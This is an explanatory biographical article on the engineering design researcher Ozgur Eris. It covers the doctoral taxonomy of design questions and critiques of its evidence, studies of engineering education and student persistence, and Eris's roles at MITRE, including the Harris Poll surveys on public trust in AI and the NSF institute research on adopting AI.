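# Ozgur Eris: from engineering design research to leading AI work at MITRE

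## Who is Ozgur Eris, and what did their Stanford doctorate find?

Ozgur Eris is an engineering design researcher who later managed artificial intelligence research. They took a first degree at the University of Washington, then a master's degree and a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Stanford University, finishing the doctorate in 2002. *Insisting on Truth at the Expense of Conceptualization* (2006) lists Eris as associate research director of Stanford's Center for Design Research. Eris then held other academic posts in design. *Inflection moments in design discourse* (Coimbra Cardoso, Badke-Schaub and Eris, 2016) lists Eris's affiliations as Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and MITRE, a US not-for-profit company that operates federally funded research and development centers. By autumn 2023 Eris was managing director of MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center, the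 company's unit for technical work on AI and autonomous systems.

Eris's doctorate was in engineering design research, the empirical study of how engineers, alone and in teams, turn needs into devices and systems. The field was loosely organized when Eris entered it. In *A treatise on order in engineering design research*, Horváth (2004) called it fragmented, if not chaotic, and argued that it should supply engineers with a proper body of knowledge. A common method is to record a team at work, transcribe the talk, sort each utterance into a category and count the utterances in each. Stempfle and Badke-Schaub (2002), for example, followed three laboratory teams through six hours of a complex design problem and classified what they said sentence by sentence. This method is so laborious that samples tend to be small, which matters for Eris's results too.

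The Center for Design Research had student design teams close at hand. Eris describes arriving at work one day to find a twelve-by-seven-foot whiteboard covered in a student team's sketches for a wireless switch in a car. Other Stanford doctoral students had already studied related subjects. Baya wrote a dissertation in 1996 on how engineers handle information in conceptual design, and Mabogunje wrote one in 1997 on measuring design performance through questions. Eris's own dissertation was titled *Perceiving, Comprehending and Measuring Design Activity through the Questions Asked while Designing*. Larry Leifer supervised it, according to the entry *Ozgur Eris, Ph.D* in Academic Tree, a database of who trained whom.

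### From a paper bicycle to a coding scheme

The project began with video recordings of four graduate engineering students who had two weeks to design, build and race a paper bicycle. Eris was reviewing the recordings in search of hypotheses. Eris (2003), in *Asking Generative Design Questions*, a conference paper drawn from the doctoral work, recalls that some of the students' questions seemed to strongly affect pivotal decisions while others led nowhere. Studying how questions and decisions relate required a way to tell different types of question apart, and Eris judged that existing knowledge of questions was too limited for design work. Eris therefore needed to develop a taxonomy of question types first.

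Eris began with four taxonomies of questions from outside design. Aristotle had distinguished between asking whether a thing exists, what it is, what attributes it has and why it is so. Dillon, writing in education research in 1984, reviewed twelve schemes for classifying research questions, found that many followed no consistent principle, and built a longer list on Aristotle's four. Wendy Lehnert, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed 13 categories so that a computer program could interpret a question before searching its memory for an answer. The psychologist Arthur Graesser added five more and applied the list to tutoring sessions for an undergraduate course in research methods. Students learned more where questions about causes, reasons, procedures or consequences were more frequent. Graesser named these deep reasoning questions.

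To find out whether such lists could cope with designers' talk, Eris took questions from three settings:

- The vehicle development center of a US car maker. Eris and Leifer (2003), in *Facilitating Product Development Knowledge Acquisition*, describe three visits, fifteen days in all over nine months. The researcher shadowed seven in-house experts, who were helping vehicle teams learn a new development process, and interviewed experts and team members.
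- The paper bicycle project, with its one team of four.
- A series of 90-minute laboratory sessions, in which 14 teams of three graduate mechanical engineering students each designed and prototyped a device for measuring the length of body contours.

Eris and Leifer had gone to the car maker to learn how experts pass on knowledge, so that setting was useful here for showing professionals at work. The laboratory was the only setting where many teams did the same task within the same time limit, and the only one where anyone could compare how well teams did.

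Eris counted as a question any "verbal utterance related to the design tasks at hand" that demanded an explicit response, verbal or not. This definition includes a request that a teammate answers by handing over a part, but excludes private thoughts and small talk. Eris then tried to place every question in a category from the published lists, but 15.4% did not fit. The conference paper gives neither the total number of questions nor a breakdown by setting, so it is unclear whether such questions were as common among professionals in Detroit-style product development as among students in a laboratory.

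Eris argued that the questions that did not fit the older taxonomies had in common what the person asking expects back. Those taxonomies are based on the premise that a question has a specific answer, or a specific set of answers, and that somebody may know it. For example, a person who asks "Why does the moon rise at night?" wants the true explanation. This is convergent thinking, which narrows down to facts that can be true or false. But someone who asks "How can one reach the moon?" wants possibilities, and at that moment does not much care whether each would work. Eris calls this divergent thinking, and named the questions that express it generative design questions.

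The test is therefore whether the asker expects the answer to be true. Eris's 2006 article illustrates this with Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of a human-powered flying machine. The aerodynamics were wrong, but Leonardo could not have known this and was exploring a concept. Centuries later, a team of NASA and MIT engineers flew the *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft, and the idea passed from concept to knowledge. Eris found the same boundary in Hatchuel and Weil's concept–knowledge theory, which treats designing as movement between propositions that are true or false for the designer and concepts that are not yet either. This agreement is between two theories and adds no data on what designers do.

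### Sorting the questions

Eris divided generative design questions into five types. People ask proposal/negotiation questions to suggest an idea or negotiate over an existing one. In scenario creation questions, they describe a hypothetical situation and ask what might follow, which tends to reveal unwritten requirements. In ideation questions, they ask how something at hand could be used, without a particular goal in mind. In method generation questions, they start with a fixed goal and ask for as many ways to achieve it as the team can think of. In enablement questions, they ask what acts, states or resources could make something possible.

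The conference paper's own sample questions show how the sorting goes:

| Sample question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Why does the moon rise at night?" | Deep reasoning | Seeks the true cause |
| "What happened when you pressed the pulley?" | Deep reasoning (causal consequence) | One event had one outcome, and the asker wants to know it |
| "How about attaching a wheel to the long LEGO piece?" | Generative (proposal/negotiation) | Offers an idea and invites others |
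| "What if the device was used on a child?" | Generative (scenario creation) | Many outcomes are possible, all hypothetical |
| "Are magnets useful in anyway?" | Generative (ideation) | Starts from an object, without a goal |
| "How can we keep the wheel from slipping?" | Generative (method generation) | Starts from a goal and seeks several means |
| "What allows you to measure distance?" | Either (enablement) | Depends on whether the asker has a known answer in mind |
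| "Do you think the wheel is more accurate?" | Neither (judgmental) | Asks for one definite opinion |

The last two rows need care because a judgmental question sounds like a proposal, although the person asking it contributes no idea. The full scheme allows for such cases. Of its 22 types, seven are deep reasoning, five are generative and ten are neither, including requests to verify a fact, define a term or state a quantity.

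The enablement question is harder to classify, because the same words can express different intentions. A designer who believes there is a known set of ways to measure distance is asking a deep reasoning question, while one who wants to collect new possibilities is asking a generative one. Eris acknowledges that only context can settle which it is, and that context matters for every type, though less than it does here. The coder therefore has to judge the designer's intentions. The usual safeguard is to have a second person code the same transcripts and report how often the two agree, but the conference paper reports no such check. The evidence is also somewhat circular. Eris built the five types from questions that didn't fit the older lists, so the types were bound to fit those questions, and testing them properly would require new transcripts.

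Still, the central observation looks sound. People in design meetings often say things like "How about a wheel?", and there was little reason to include such remarks in a scheme made for tutoring sessions or for a question-answering program.

### The link with team performance

The doctoral research produced a taxonomy of questions, but its stronger claim is that the question types are related to how well teams design. In the *Introduction* to a book on the research, Eris (2004) states that a correlation between teams' question asking and their performance demonstrates the validity of the whole model. According to the 2006 article, only the combined incidence of deep reasoning and generative design questions correlated with performance in a simulated design exercise. Eris interprets this as evidence that the two types complement each other, since a team has to both create and test concepts.

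The published accounts are not fully consistent. In August 2003, a year after the dissertation, the conference paper said the link "can only be hypothesized", most likely because that paper presents only the taxonomy. In the same year, Eris (2003) summarized the dissertation's main findings in *Manifestation of Divergent-Convergent Thinking in Question Asking and Decision Making Processes*, under a subtitle that includes "a performance dimension". The hypothesis also had each kind of question correlating with performance, whereas the 2006 article reports a correlation for the two kinds together but not for either alone.

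The sample size also differs. Fourteen teams of three make 42 designers, but a 2005 article on engineering education by Dym, Agogino, Eris, Frey and Leifer gives 36 designers, which would make twelve teams, and more than 2,000 questions. Eris may have used two teams as pilots or dropped them from the analysis, but the conference paper mentions neither, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. If there were twelve teams, 2,000 questions works out to about one every half minute per team, so there was plenty of talk to code. The number of teams limits the statistics, because each team has only one performance score.

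Twelve or fourteen scores are too few to measure a correlation precisely. Neither the 2006 article nor the abstract of the book's introduction gives the size of the correlation or explains how Eris scored performance. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. With fourteen teams, it has to exceed about 0.53 to pass the conventional 5% test of significance, and with twelve, about 0.58. If the fourteen teams had shown a correlation of 0.6, which would be strong for research on human behavior, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to about 0.86, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

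The finding that only the combined count mattered is also weaker evidence for complementarity than it appears. If deep reasoning and generative questions each had a separate correlation of 0.45 with performance, neither correlation would be significant with fourteen teams. But if the two counts were independent and varied equally, their sum would correlate with performance at 0.45 × √2, or about 0.64, which would be significant. So the pattern that Eris reports could appear without the two kinds of question helping each other. Evidence that they do would be that generative questions help more in teams that also ask many deep reasoning questions, and testing for this takes far more than fourteen teams.

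Asking generative questions may lead to better devices, but it is just as possible that able engineers both ask more of these questions and build better prototypes, or that a team whose device is going well has more to ask about. An experiment that trained only half the teams to ask generative questions could begin to separate these explanations.

### Questions against decisions

In the book, Eris makes this result part of a larger argument about what designing is. An influential school of engineering theory treats design as decision making, and Eris's 2003 summary of the dissertation cites two texts from that school, one by Hazelrigg and one by Howard. In the theory's simplest form, the designer lists the options, estimates how likely each is to lead to each outcome, assigns a value to every outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value. In symbols, the designer chooses the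 option *a* from a set *A* that maximizes the sum of *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where *p* is probability and *u* is value.

In *Effective Inquiry for Innovative Engineering Design*, Eris (2004) objects that this describes only the visible part of the work: "Decisions form the tip of the iceberg; Questions keep it afloat". Designers need good information to decide well, and they must ask good questions to get it. Eris calls this relation a duality between questions and decisions. The formula doesn't specify where the set of options *A* comes from, and a designer who chooses perfectly among three mediocre options still ends up with a mediocre device. A team fills that set by asking generative design questions and improves the probabilities by asking deep reasoning questions.

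In *Synthesizing a Question-Centric Design Thinking Model*, a chapter of the same book, Eris (2004) treats question asking as a process, an act of creative negotiation, and a mechanism for managing divergent and convergent thinking. Eris uses the idea of a mechanism to outline how questions lead to decisions. The team starts from requirements, turns them into concepts by asking generative questions, and then turns the concepts into specifications by asking deep reasoning questions. In the laboratory task, for example, a team that has to measure a curved surface might propose a rolling wheel, worry that it will slip, think up ways to stop it slipping, try one, and ask what happened. The team decides to use a wheel only at the end, after its questions have largely settled the choice.

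This is persuasive as a description, and it identifies a real gap in the simplest decision models. But a decision theorist could reply that continuing to look for options is itself a choice, one that takes time and has an expected benefit, so the theory can include it. On that view, questions are one more thing to decide about, and the duality is a matter of emphasis. The laboratory correlation cannot settle the dispute, because it relates questions directly to performance and leaves decisions out. Both sides would predict that teams that inquire more tend to do better. Evidence for the duality would have to link individual questions to individual decisions, a connection Eris noticed in the bicycle video, and show that better questions came before better decisions.

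Later researchers have mostly adopted or revised the taxonomy. Aurisicchio, Bracewell and Wallace (2007), in *Characterising Design Questions That Involve Reasoning*, compared it with three other classifications of designers' questions and found that only Eris's had any structure, while the others were flat lists. They also criticized all four for not connecting types of question to the activities and problems that designers are working on when they ask. Their own data came from industry. A researcher spent nine weeks doing design work in an engineering department, twelve designers kept diaries of their questions for five weeks, and ten shadowing sessions lasted seven hours each. They sorted questions by whether the designer wanted to generate a solution, analyze it or evaluate it. "How can I retain the seal in place?" is a generation question in their scheme and would be method generation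 in Eris's. Finding a similar distinction between generating and checking among working engineers gives Eris some support, though Aurisicchio and colleagues did not compare questions with performance.

In *Dealing with Ambiguity* (2020), Scalone, Atman and colleagues applied Eris's categories to the questions of six experts, who thought aloud for up to three hours while designing a playground. Three designed playgrounds for a living and three were engineers from other fields. Fact-finding and deep reasoning questions were common for all six, especially early on, with generative questions scattered among them. This doesn't quite fit the view that a design team first opens up options and then narrows them down. The study does not test the correlation between questions and performance, because the six worked alone and the researchers had chosen the engineers for their high design scores, so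 quality varied little. Coimbra Cardoso and colleagues, including Eris, came closer to the mechanism when they found that high-level questions helped bring about turning points in a student group's idea generation, but they also did not study whether the finished design was good.

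## What did Eris research and teach in their academic posts?

After the doctorate, Eris held academic posts at Stanford, at Olin College of Engineering in Massachusetts and at Delft University of Technology. The affiliations on Eris's papers give only rough dates for these posts, because a paper can appear a year or more after its author has moved. Eris's 2006 article lists the research post at Stanford. *A Preliminary Analysis of Correlates of Engineering Persistence* (Eris, Chachra and colleagues, 2007) lists Eris as an assistant professor of mechanical engineering and design at Olin, so the move probably happened in 2006 or 2007. Ohland, Sheppard and colleagues (2008) also place Eris at Olin. *A Framework for Reaching Common Understanding During Sketching in Design Teams* (Nik Ahmad Ariff, Badke-Schaub and colleagues, 2012) places Eris at Delft, so the second move came between 2008 and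 2012. Papers from 2014 and 2015 also list Delft, and the one from 2016 lists both Delft and MITRE.

At Olin, Eris rose to associate professor of design and mechanical engineering, the title given in an undated online profile, bepress' *About Ozgur Eris*. The profile lists three courses: Design Nature, User Oriented Collaborative Design, and Advanced Design Theory. In a statement of research aims there, Eris starts from the premise that engineers' thinking shows in the systems they design, so the performance of those systems depends on "our ability to understand, manage, and augment our cognition". Eris aimed to discover the basic mechanisms of that thinking and then develop methods and information technologies that help design teams work together and perform better. The correlation from the doctoral experiment was Eris's most direct support for this empirical premise.

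### Teaching engineers to diverge

In 2005 Eris published *Engineering Design Thinking, Teaching, and Learning* with Dym, Agogino, Frey and Leifer. The five authors start from the premise that the purpose of engineering education is to graduate engineers who can design, and they argue that most engineering courses train only half of the thinking that design requires.

In a thermodynamics course, for example, a student applies established principles to a well-specified problem and reaches an answer that the teacher can verify. Dym and colleagues treat this as a way of asking questions. The student asks what is given, which principle applies and what follows from it, and each question narrows the possibilities. Designers need this skill, but they also need to ask generative design questions, whose answers need not be true, and such courses give them little practice in asking these. The exams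 even discourage it, because a student who answered a thermodynamics question with several possible but unverified concepts would not get the marks.

Dym and colleagues discuss project-based learning at greater length than any other remedy. In this approach, students carry out an open-ended project, usually in a team and often for an outside client. Dym and colleagues describe it as the most favored way of teaching design at the time. Because a project has no set answer, students have to come up with options before they can analyze any. The paper concentrates on first-year "cornerstone" courses, which introduce design before students have taken most of their engineering science, and on courses whose team members are at universities in different countries.

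Dym and colleagues could cite Eris's laboratory sessions as evidence that divergent inquiry is important, but those sessions did not measure how courses affect students. To show that engineering courses neglect divergent inquiry, and that this matters, researchers would have to record the questions students ask at the start and end of a degree, or compare students from lecture-heavy and project-heavy programs. Researchers had assessed project-based learning in real courses, but much of their evidence was about students' interest in engineering and whether they stayed in it. A student can enjoy a project, and stay in engineering because of it, without getting better at generating concepts. Dym and colleagues close with a list of research questions that would need answers before anyone could say which teaching practices work best.

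A thermodynamics teacher could also reasonably reply that a degree has a fixed number of hours, that nobody can check a concept without analysis, and that brainstorming may be easier to learn at work than heat transfer. The argument that courses neglect divergent inquiry is plausible, but a university can't use it to decide how many hours to move from analysis to divergent inquiry.

Another problem with team projects is that a team can finish a good device even though each member has practiced only part of the work. Academic Tree lists a 2010 conference paper on "gender-correlated task division" that Eris wrote with Linder, Somerville and others, so Eris was aware that students may not divide the work evenly.

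Eris returned to teaching methods in *Engineering Design Education* (Atman, Eris and colleagues, 2014), a handbook chapter that gives two worked examples of using research in the classroom. In one, teachers bring laboratory findings about design processes to their students. In the other, they observe a project course, analyze what they see and then intervene. The authors say the examples demonstrate the efficacy of both approaches. That seems too strong, because the examples show that teachers can use them, but showing efficacy would require a comparison with students who were taught another way.

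### Who stays in engineering?

Eris also studied why students stay in engineering or leave. The Persistence in Engineering survey was part of a larger project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on how engineering students learn. The survey distinguished academic persistence, the intention to complete an engineering major, from professional persistence, the intention to practice, research or teach engineering for at least three years after graduating.

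In fall 2003, the researchers invited all incoming students at four US campuses who had expressed interest in engineering, and enrolled 160 volunteers, 40 from each campus. Of these, 61% were men and 39% women. The students answered the survey seven times over four years. Its questions covered, among other things, why they had chosen engineering, how confident they were in various skills, how their teachers taught, and how often they skipped classes or handed in work late. The researchers combined related answers into scores from 0 to 1.

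Eris and colleagues reported interim results after six rounds. They had complete data for 141 students, of whom 107 were still majoring in engineering and 34 had left, a persistence rate of 76%. The rate was 80% for women and 73% for men. Eris, Chachra, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Outcomes of a Longitudinal Administration of the Persistence in Engineering Survey*, then analyzed all seven rounds, and fewer of the differences stood out:

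| Measure | Students who left, compared with those who stayed (2007) | Among the correlates of persistence highlighted in 2010? |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' influence on choosing engineering | Higher | Yes |
| High school teachers' or mentors' influence | Lower | Yes |
| Confidence in math and science | Lower | Yes |
| Skipping classes, late or poor work | Higher | No |
| Experience of team projects | Slightly lower | No |
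| Financial motivation | Similar | No |

The change of statistical method probably explains part of this. In 2007 the researchers pooled the answers from all rounds and compared the two groups with t-tests, which treat six answers from one student as if they came from six students. They warned that this would probably overestimate the differences. If every student gave the same answers each time, the test would understate the standard error by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and a result that just reached p = 0.0005 would really have a p-value of about 0.15. For the final analysis they used repeated measures analysis of variance, which accounts for the same people answering each time. Confidence in math and science still distinguished the groups, so that finding deserves more trust than the interim results.

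Even the better analysis could easily miss small differences. With 107 students in one group and 34 in the other, a single round has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is a little over half a standard deviation. The lack of significant differences on most measures is therefore weak evidence that those measures don't matter. The survey also had 24 measures besides the two of persistence itself, so at the 5% level about one of them would differ significantly by chance alone.

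The students were also volunteers, and they stayed in engineering more often than the national average, which the researchers put at about 60%. People who sign up for a four-year study of engineering students may be unusually committed, and those who leave engineering may do so for different reasons than other students who leave.

The survey's results on projects are the most relevant to the argument about teaching. In 2007 the students who left reported slightly less experience of team projects, but the difference was not significant in any single round. It is also hard to interpret, because a student who has switched to history will have fewer engineering projects. The survey's closest measure of divergent thinking was confidence in solving open-ended problems, and the interim results list no difference there. The survey did not refute the case for project-based learning, but it gave it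 little support.

Among students who left engineering, the stated intention to complete the major fell sharply at least two semesters before they left, which would give a university time to talk to them. How well this drop would work as a warning sign depends on how many of the students who stayed had a similar one. The 2010 article also recommends more mentoring before college, but its data don't show that this would keep more students in engineering. Students with inspiring science teachers may have attended better schools or been keener from the start.

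Two larger studies put the survey in context. Ohland and colleagues, including Eris, used student records from several institutions and found that engineering students were about as likely to stay in their major as students in other fields. The team also developed a shorter national survey to check its findings on a broader sample. *Exploring the Engineering Student Experience* (Sheppard, Gilmartin and colleagues, 2010), which Eris co-wrote, reported the results.

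### Designing at a distance

Members of course teams spread over several countries cannot work over the same drawing, and Eris spent several years studying how this affects communication. At a symposium on design thinking, Eris and Martalero (2010) presented *A Comparative Analysis of Collaborative Sketching Interactions of Designers*, which compared designers in the same room with designers in different places. Eris, Martelaro and Badke-Schaub (2014) followed with a journal article from Delft, *A comparative analysis of multimodel communication during design sketching*, which compared how the two kinds of team communicate through speech, gesture and sketching.

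These three channels are hard to separate. A designer might point to the corner of a sketch, say "it bends here" and show the movement with a hand. A transcript would lose most of the message, and a remote partner who could see the drawing but not the hand would have much the same problem as someone reading the transcript. Eris's doctoral method shares this limit, because a taxonomy of questions works mainly on what people say. *Prototyping with your hands* (Cash and Maier, 2016) cites the 2014 article for the view that gesture supports both communication and thinking in design, and that software for designers could make use of it.

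Moving a team apart also changes the equipment, the drawing surface and what each person can see, so a difference between working together and working apart may be due to a particular video link rather than distance. Results can also date quickly as the equipment improves. Even a careful count of gestures or sketches does not show whether the partner understood them or whether the team designed anything better.

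*Conversations Around Design Sketches* (Nik Ahmad Ariff, Badke-Schaub and Eris, 2012), from a smaller Delft project, examines how designers in a group share their mental models, or individual understanding of the design, when a communication channel is missing. Speech helped, but teams could still work on design problems without it and seemed to compensate by drawing. The paper presents the study as exploratory. The results suggest that a team that loses one channel will shift its communication to another, though the shift may still slow the work or lower its quality.

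Eris's stated aims included developing technology as well as studying designers, and one project from the Delft years produced a tool for nurses. *Hands-Free Image Capture, Data Tagging and Transfer Using Google Glass* (Aldaz, Shluzas and colleagues, 2015), which lists Eris among its seven authors, describes a system for photographing chronic wounds with a computer worn like a pair of glasses. A nurse scans the patient's barcode by looking at it and takes a picture by blinking twice, which leaves both hands free. In a test of nurses' preferences, sixteen nurses at Stanford Hospital tried the system on mannequins rather than patients and compared it with the hospital's phone app. They preferred the glasses for keeping the procedure sterile, but were divided on image quality and ease of use. Only two nurses started a video by voice at the first attempt, and the software had a word error rate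 of 21% when they dictated notes.

### Questions that change the problem

In the 2016 study, Eris returned to the subject of their doctorate, this time looking at individual questions. Coimbra Cardoso and colleagues analyzed the idea generation sessions of one multidisciplinary group of students, who had to design new concepts for celebrating birthdays. They looked for inflection moments, when the conversation turned and the group began to frame the problem differently, and examined what led up to them.

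The high-level questions that helped bring about these moments grew out of reflection. The group first looked back on what it had been doing, and someone then asked a question based on that. In an invented example, a group might spend ten minutes on cakes and presents until one member remarks that every idea so far assumes a party, and asks what a birthday could be for someone who lives alone. The ideas that follow address a different problem. Coimbra Cardoso and colleagues interpret the reflection as resistance to design fixation, designers' tendency to stick to their first ideas or to familiar examples, and propose a model of how inquiry counteracts it.

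This is the most detailed account in Eris's work of how a question might change a design, but it comes from one group doing one task. That task was also very different from building a measuring device, since a birthday concept has no mechanism that can fail. To test the interpretation about fixation, researchers would need to compare this group with groups that did get stuck and see whether those groups reflected less. The order of events is also not enough to show that the questions caused the turns. A group that is tired of an idea may be about to change direction anyway, and someone may only be announcing the change by asking the question. High-level questions may also be so common in idea generation that one comes shortly before almost any moment a researcher picks. Researchers could check this by counting such questions in stretches of conversation where nothing changed, with the counting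 done by someone who doesn't know which stretches those are.

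## Which roles did Eris hold at MITRE while the Harris Poll surveys ran?

Eris was MITRE's chief engineer for AI and autonomy in May 2023 and managing director of its AI and Autonomy Innovation Center by that autumn. The Harris Poll, a US polling firm, surveyed Americans about AI for MITRE in November 2022 and July 2023, but no dated document shows which post Eris held in either month. Eris's known connection with the surveys is slight. Eris spoke to the press about the second, and MITRE cited the first as a reason for research that Eris was going to help lead.

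### MITRE and its AI center

A federally funded research and development center is a research organization funded by a US government agency and run by an outside body, such as a university or a not-for-profit company. Federal procurement rules reserve this arrangement for long-term needs that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The center's staff may see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data. In return, the operator must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its access to compete with private firms. An agency choosing between suppliers can therefore get technical advice from people who are not competing to supply it.

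MITRE operates several of these centers, has about 10,000 employees and runs its own research program. The centers support agencies in defense, health care, national security, cybersecurity and other fields, according to the introduction to *MITRE on National S&T Strategy*, ChinaTalk's interview with the company's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy. MITRE's brochure *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2017) describes engineering models that helped the Department of Veterans Affairs allocate its budget. MITRE says the models contributed to a program that reduced homelessness among veterans by more than 45% in a few years.

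The AI and Autonomy Innovation Center is part of MITRE Labs, the company's in-house technical organization, and supplies expertise for government work. It is not one of the federally funded centers. MITRE's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center* lists areas including generative AI, language technology, machine perception, robotics, the testing of AI systems, teamwork between people and AI, and AI assurance, which is MITRE's term for finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI-enabled system throughout its life. An undated MITRE job advertisement puts the center's staff at 200 "and growing", or roughly 2% of the company's employees.

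### Eris's titles

The earliest sign of Eris at MITRE is the 2016 article that lists both Delft and MITRE. Eris had therefore probably joined by 2016, but it isn't clear when or in what post. Eris's page on MITRE's website gives neither a joining date nor a biography. The first dated job title is in a MITRE press release of May 4, 2023, which calls Eris the company's chief engineer for AI and autonomy.

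Eris's title of managing director first appears in a Computerworld story about the second survey. Hi-Network reposted the story without a date, but it must have come out between mid-September and the end of November 2023, because it covers results that MITRE published on September 19 and dates ChatGPT's launch to "last Nov. 30".

| Date | Event | Eris's title in a document of that date |
|---|---|---|
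| 2016 | Article lists Delft and MITRE | Affiliation only |
| November 3–7, 2022 | Harris Poll runs the first survey | Unknown |
| May 4, 2023 | MITRE announces its part in a new AI institute | Chief engineer for AI and autonomy |
| July 13–17, 2023 | Harris Poll runs the second survey | Unknown |
| Autumn 2023 | Computerworld reports on the second survey | Managing director of the center |
| January 31, 2025 | Seminar at Carnegie Mellon University | Managing director of the center |
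| June 2025 or later | MITRE's web page on Eris | Subject matter expert |

The second survey began ten weeks after the press release and ended about nine weeks before MITRE published the results. Eris could have held either title during that survey, or both, since the head of a technical center may also be a chief engineer. The first survey is even harder to match with a post because it ended almost six months before his first dated title.

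It is also unclear who led the center in November 2022. The University of Texas at Austin's undated profile *Mikel Rodriguez* names Rodriguez, a computer vision researcher, as the center's director. MITRE (2025) announced in July that Rodriguez, who had "previously led" the center, was returning as a MITRE Fellow, a senior technical post, after working at Google DeepMind. Neither document gives dates for Rodriguez's time leading the center. Rodriguez may have been in charge during the first survey or may already have left, and someone else could have led the center between Rodriguez and Eris.

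The seminar listing from AI Institutes (2025), a website for the US national AI research institutes, shows that Eris was still managing director in January 2025. Eris's page on MITRE's website now uses the title "Subject Matter Expert". The page lists a publication from June 2025, so it was updated after the seminar. Eris may have stepped down by then, or MITRE may use the title for any staff whose expertise it wants to advertise.

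### The two surveys

The Harris Poll ran both surveys online through its omnibus service, which combines questions from different clients into one questionnaire. The first had 2,050 respondents and the second 2,063, all US residents aged 18 or over. The pollsters weighted the answers to match the adult population. For the first survey, MITRE (2023) also reported the answers of 200 "tech experts", a separate group who worked in technology and followed it closely. Of these, 66% agreed that today's AI technologies are safe and secure, compared with 48% of the public.

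By July 2023 the public figure had dropped to 39%. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reported changes on several other statements too:

| Statement | Agreed, November 2022 | Agreed, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI technologies are safe and secure | 48% | 39% |
| AI is ready for mission-critical use in defense and national security | 54% | 46% |
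| The primary purpose of AI is to assist, enhance and empower consumers | 71% | 64% |
| Industry should invest more in AI assurance | 70% | 81% |

The nine-point fall is too large to be due to sampling chance. If both samples were random, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about three points, and weighting would widen it only somewhat. Online samples are not random, and people who answer online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others. But that bias was probably similar in both rounds, so the change is more reliable than either percentage alone.

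The meaning of the change is less certain. OpenAI launched ChatGPT three weeks after the first survey closed. Rob Jekielek, managing director of the Harris Poll, told Computerworld that discussion of generative AI's dangers and the lack of regulation may have reduced trust. Two polls can't test this explanation. The statement also refers to "today's" AI, and respondents may have thought of film recommendations in 2022 and chatbots in 2023. Some could have changed their answer because they were judging a different technology.

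Distrust was not rising steadily either. The report on the first survey compares answers from November 2022 with those of 2,037 people in October 2021, and concern had fallen on all five risks in the question. The share who worried about AI determining the actions of core infrastructure, such as water and electricity, fell from 77% to 63%. These questions were about specific worries rather than safety in general, so they aren't directly comparable with the 48% and 39%, but they make a long decline in trust look doubtful. MITRE's *AI Trends*, the web page for the second survey, nevertheless says that distrust "has grown over time". It also gives 39% as the result for November 2022 in one paragraph, which must be a mistake, since its list of findings has the figure falling nine points to 39%.

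A general question about safety also doesn't show how much people's answers depend on what the AI is used for. In the first survey, 72% were comfortable with AI that recommends films and series, 49% with AI that helps process federal benefits, and 35% with driverless ride-share cars. Douglas Robbins, MITRE's vice president for engineering and prototyping, concluded in the MITRE (2023) press release that distrust could confine AI mostly to less important tasks.

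MITRE, which commissioned the surveys, had a stake in the results. Futurism's *Ahhh Freak Out*, a news report on the first survey, cited the company's enthusiasm for AI as a caveat. MITRE also works on AI assurance, and the surveys asked whether people agreed that industry should invest more in it. Few people object to a measure that would "protect the public", as the first survey put it, especially when the statement doesn't mention the cost. The 11-point rise is still informative if the wording stayed the same, but the 81% is weak evidence of how much assurance people would pay for.

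### Eris's part in the surveys

MITRE's press releases on the surveys and the full report on the first survey quote Robbins and Jekielek but do not mention Eris. In the Computerworld story, Eris explained what MITRE means by AI assurance, while Robbins and Jekielek commented on the results. MITRE's short notice about that story, titled *Computerworld*, quotes Robbins instead of Eris.

None of these documents mentions Eris designing or analyzing the surveys. They don't name the people at MITRE who did that work, so Eris could have contributed without credit. Eris had relevant experience from working on a four-year survey of engineering students, but that isn't evidence that they worked on these surveys.

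The May 2023 press release cites the first survey's 48% figure to show the relevance of a new research program on AI adoption. Eris was one of the program's two leaders.

### Research on the adoption of AI

The program was part of the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, which the National Science Foundation created with a $20 million grant to Carnegie Mellon University. The money was to last five years, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making*. The institute was one of seven the foundation announced together, at a total cost of $140 million. TribLive, a local news site, reported that the institute was due to open on June 1, 2023, with a team of about 30 researchers and educators.

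It aims to build AI tools that help people make decisions in disaster management and public health. An emergency manager might use one to decide where to send rescue teams after a hurricane. But the tool doesn't help if the manager ignores it, or if residents refuse to follow a decision because AI had a part in it. So, according to the press release, MITRE researchers Paul Lehner and Eris were to lead research into what makes officials, organizations and the public accept decisions made with AI. The possible factors include ethics, risk, equity and transparency, and an agency can control only some of them.

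MITRE was also supposed to help put the institute's results into use. In the release, Eris said this meant identifying national decision problems that suited the institute, connecting its researchers with federal agencies, and finding ways for those agencies to adopt the researchers' work. Aarti Singh, the institute's director, expected MITRE to help build a large collection of past and current uses of AI so that researchers could study why some catch on.

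Other documents suggest that Lehner led the research itself. The announcement from Harvard SEAS, the engineering school at one of the partner universities, names only Lehner as leader of the adoption work. Carnegie Mellon's *Who We Are*, the institute's staff list, puts Lehner in the social, cognitive and behavioral science team and Eris in the education, collaboration and knowledge transfer team. Carnegie Mellon's *AI-SDM Research* also lists Lehner as the sole lead on adoption, and doesn't mention the planned collection of uses. Eris may have shared the lead at first and then moved to knowledge transfer, or the press release may have described two different jobs as one. At the January 2025 seminar, Eris and other MITRE staff spoke about AI assurance.

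The clearest research result so far comes from a paper Eris did not co-write, *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025). Lehner and Yeo examine decisions to deploy AI by comparing what people decide with AI's help to what they would have decided without it. They argue that a bad decision that would not have happened without the AI can harm the person who chose to deploy it far more than an ordinary mistake, while a good decision the AI made possible may bring that person little extra credit.

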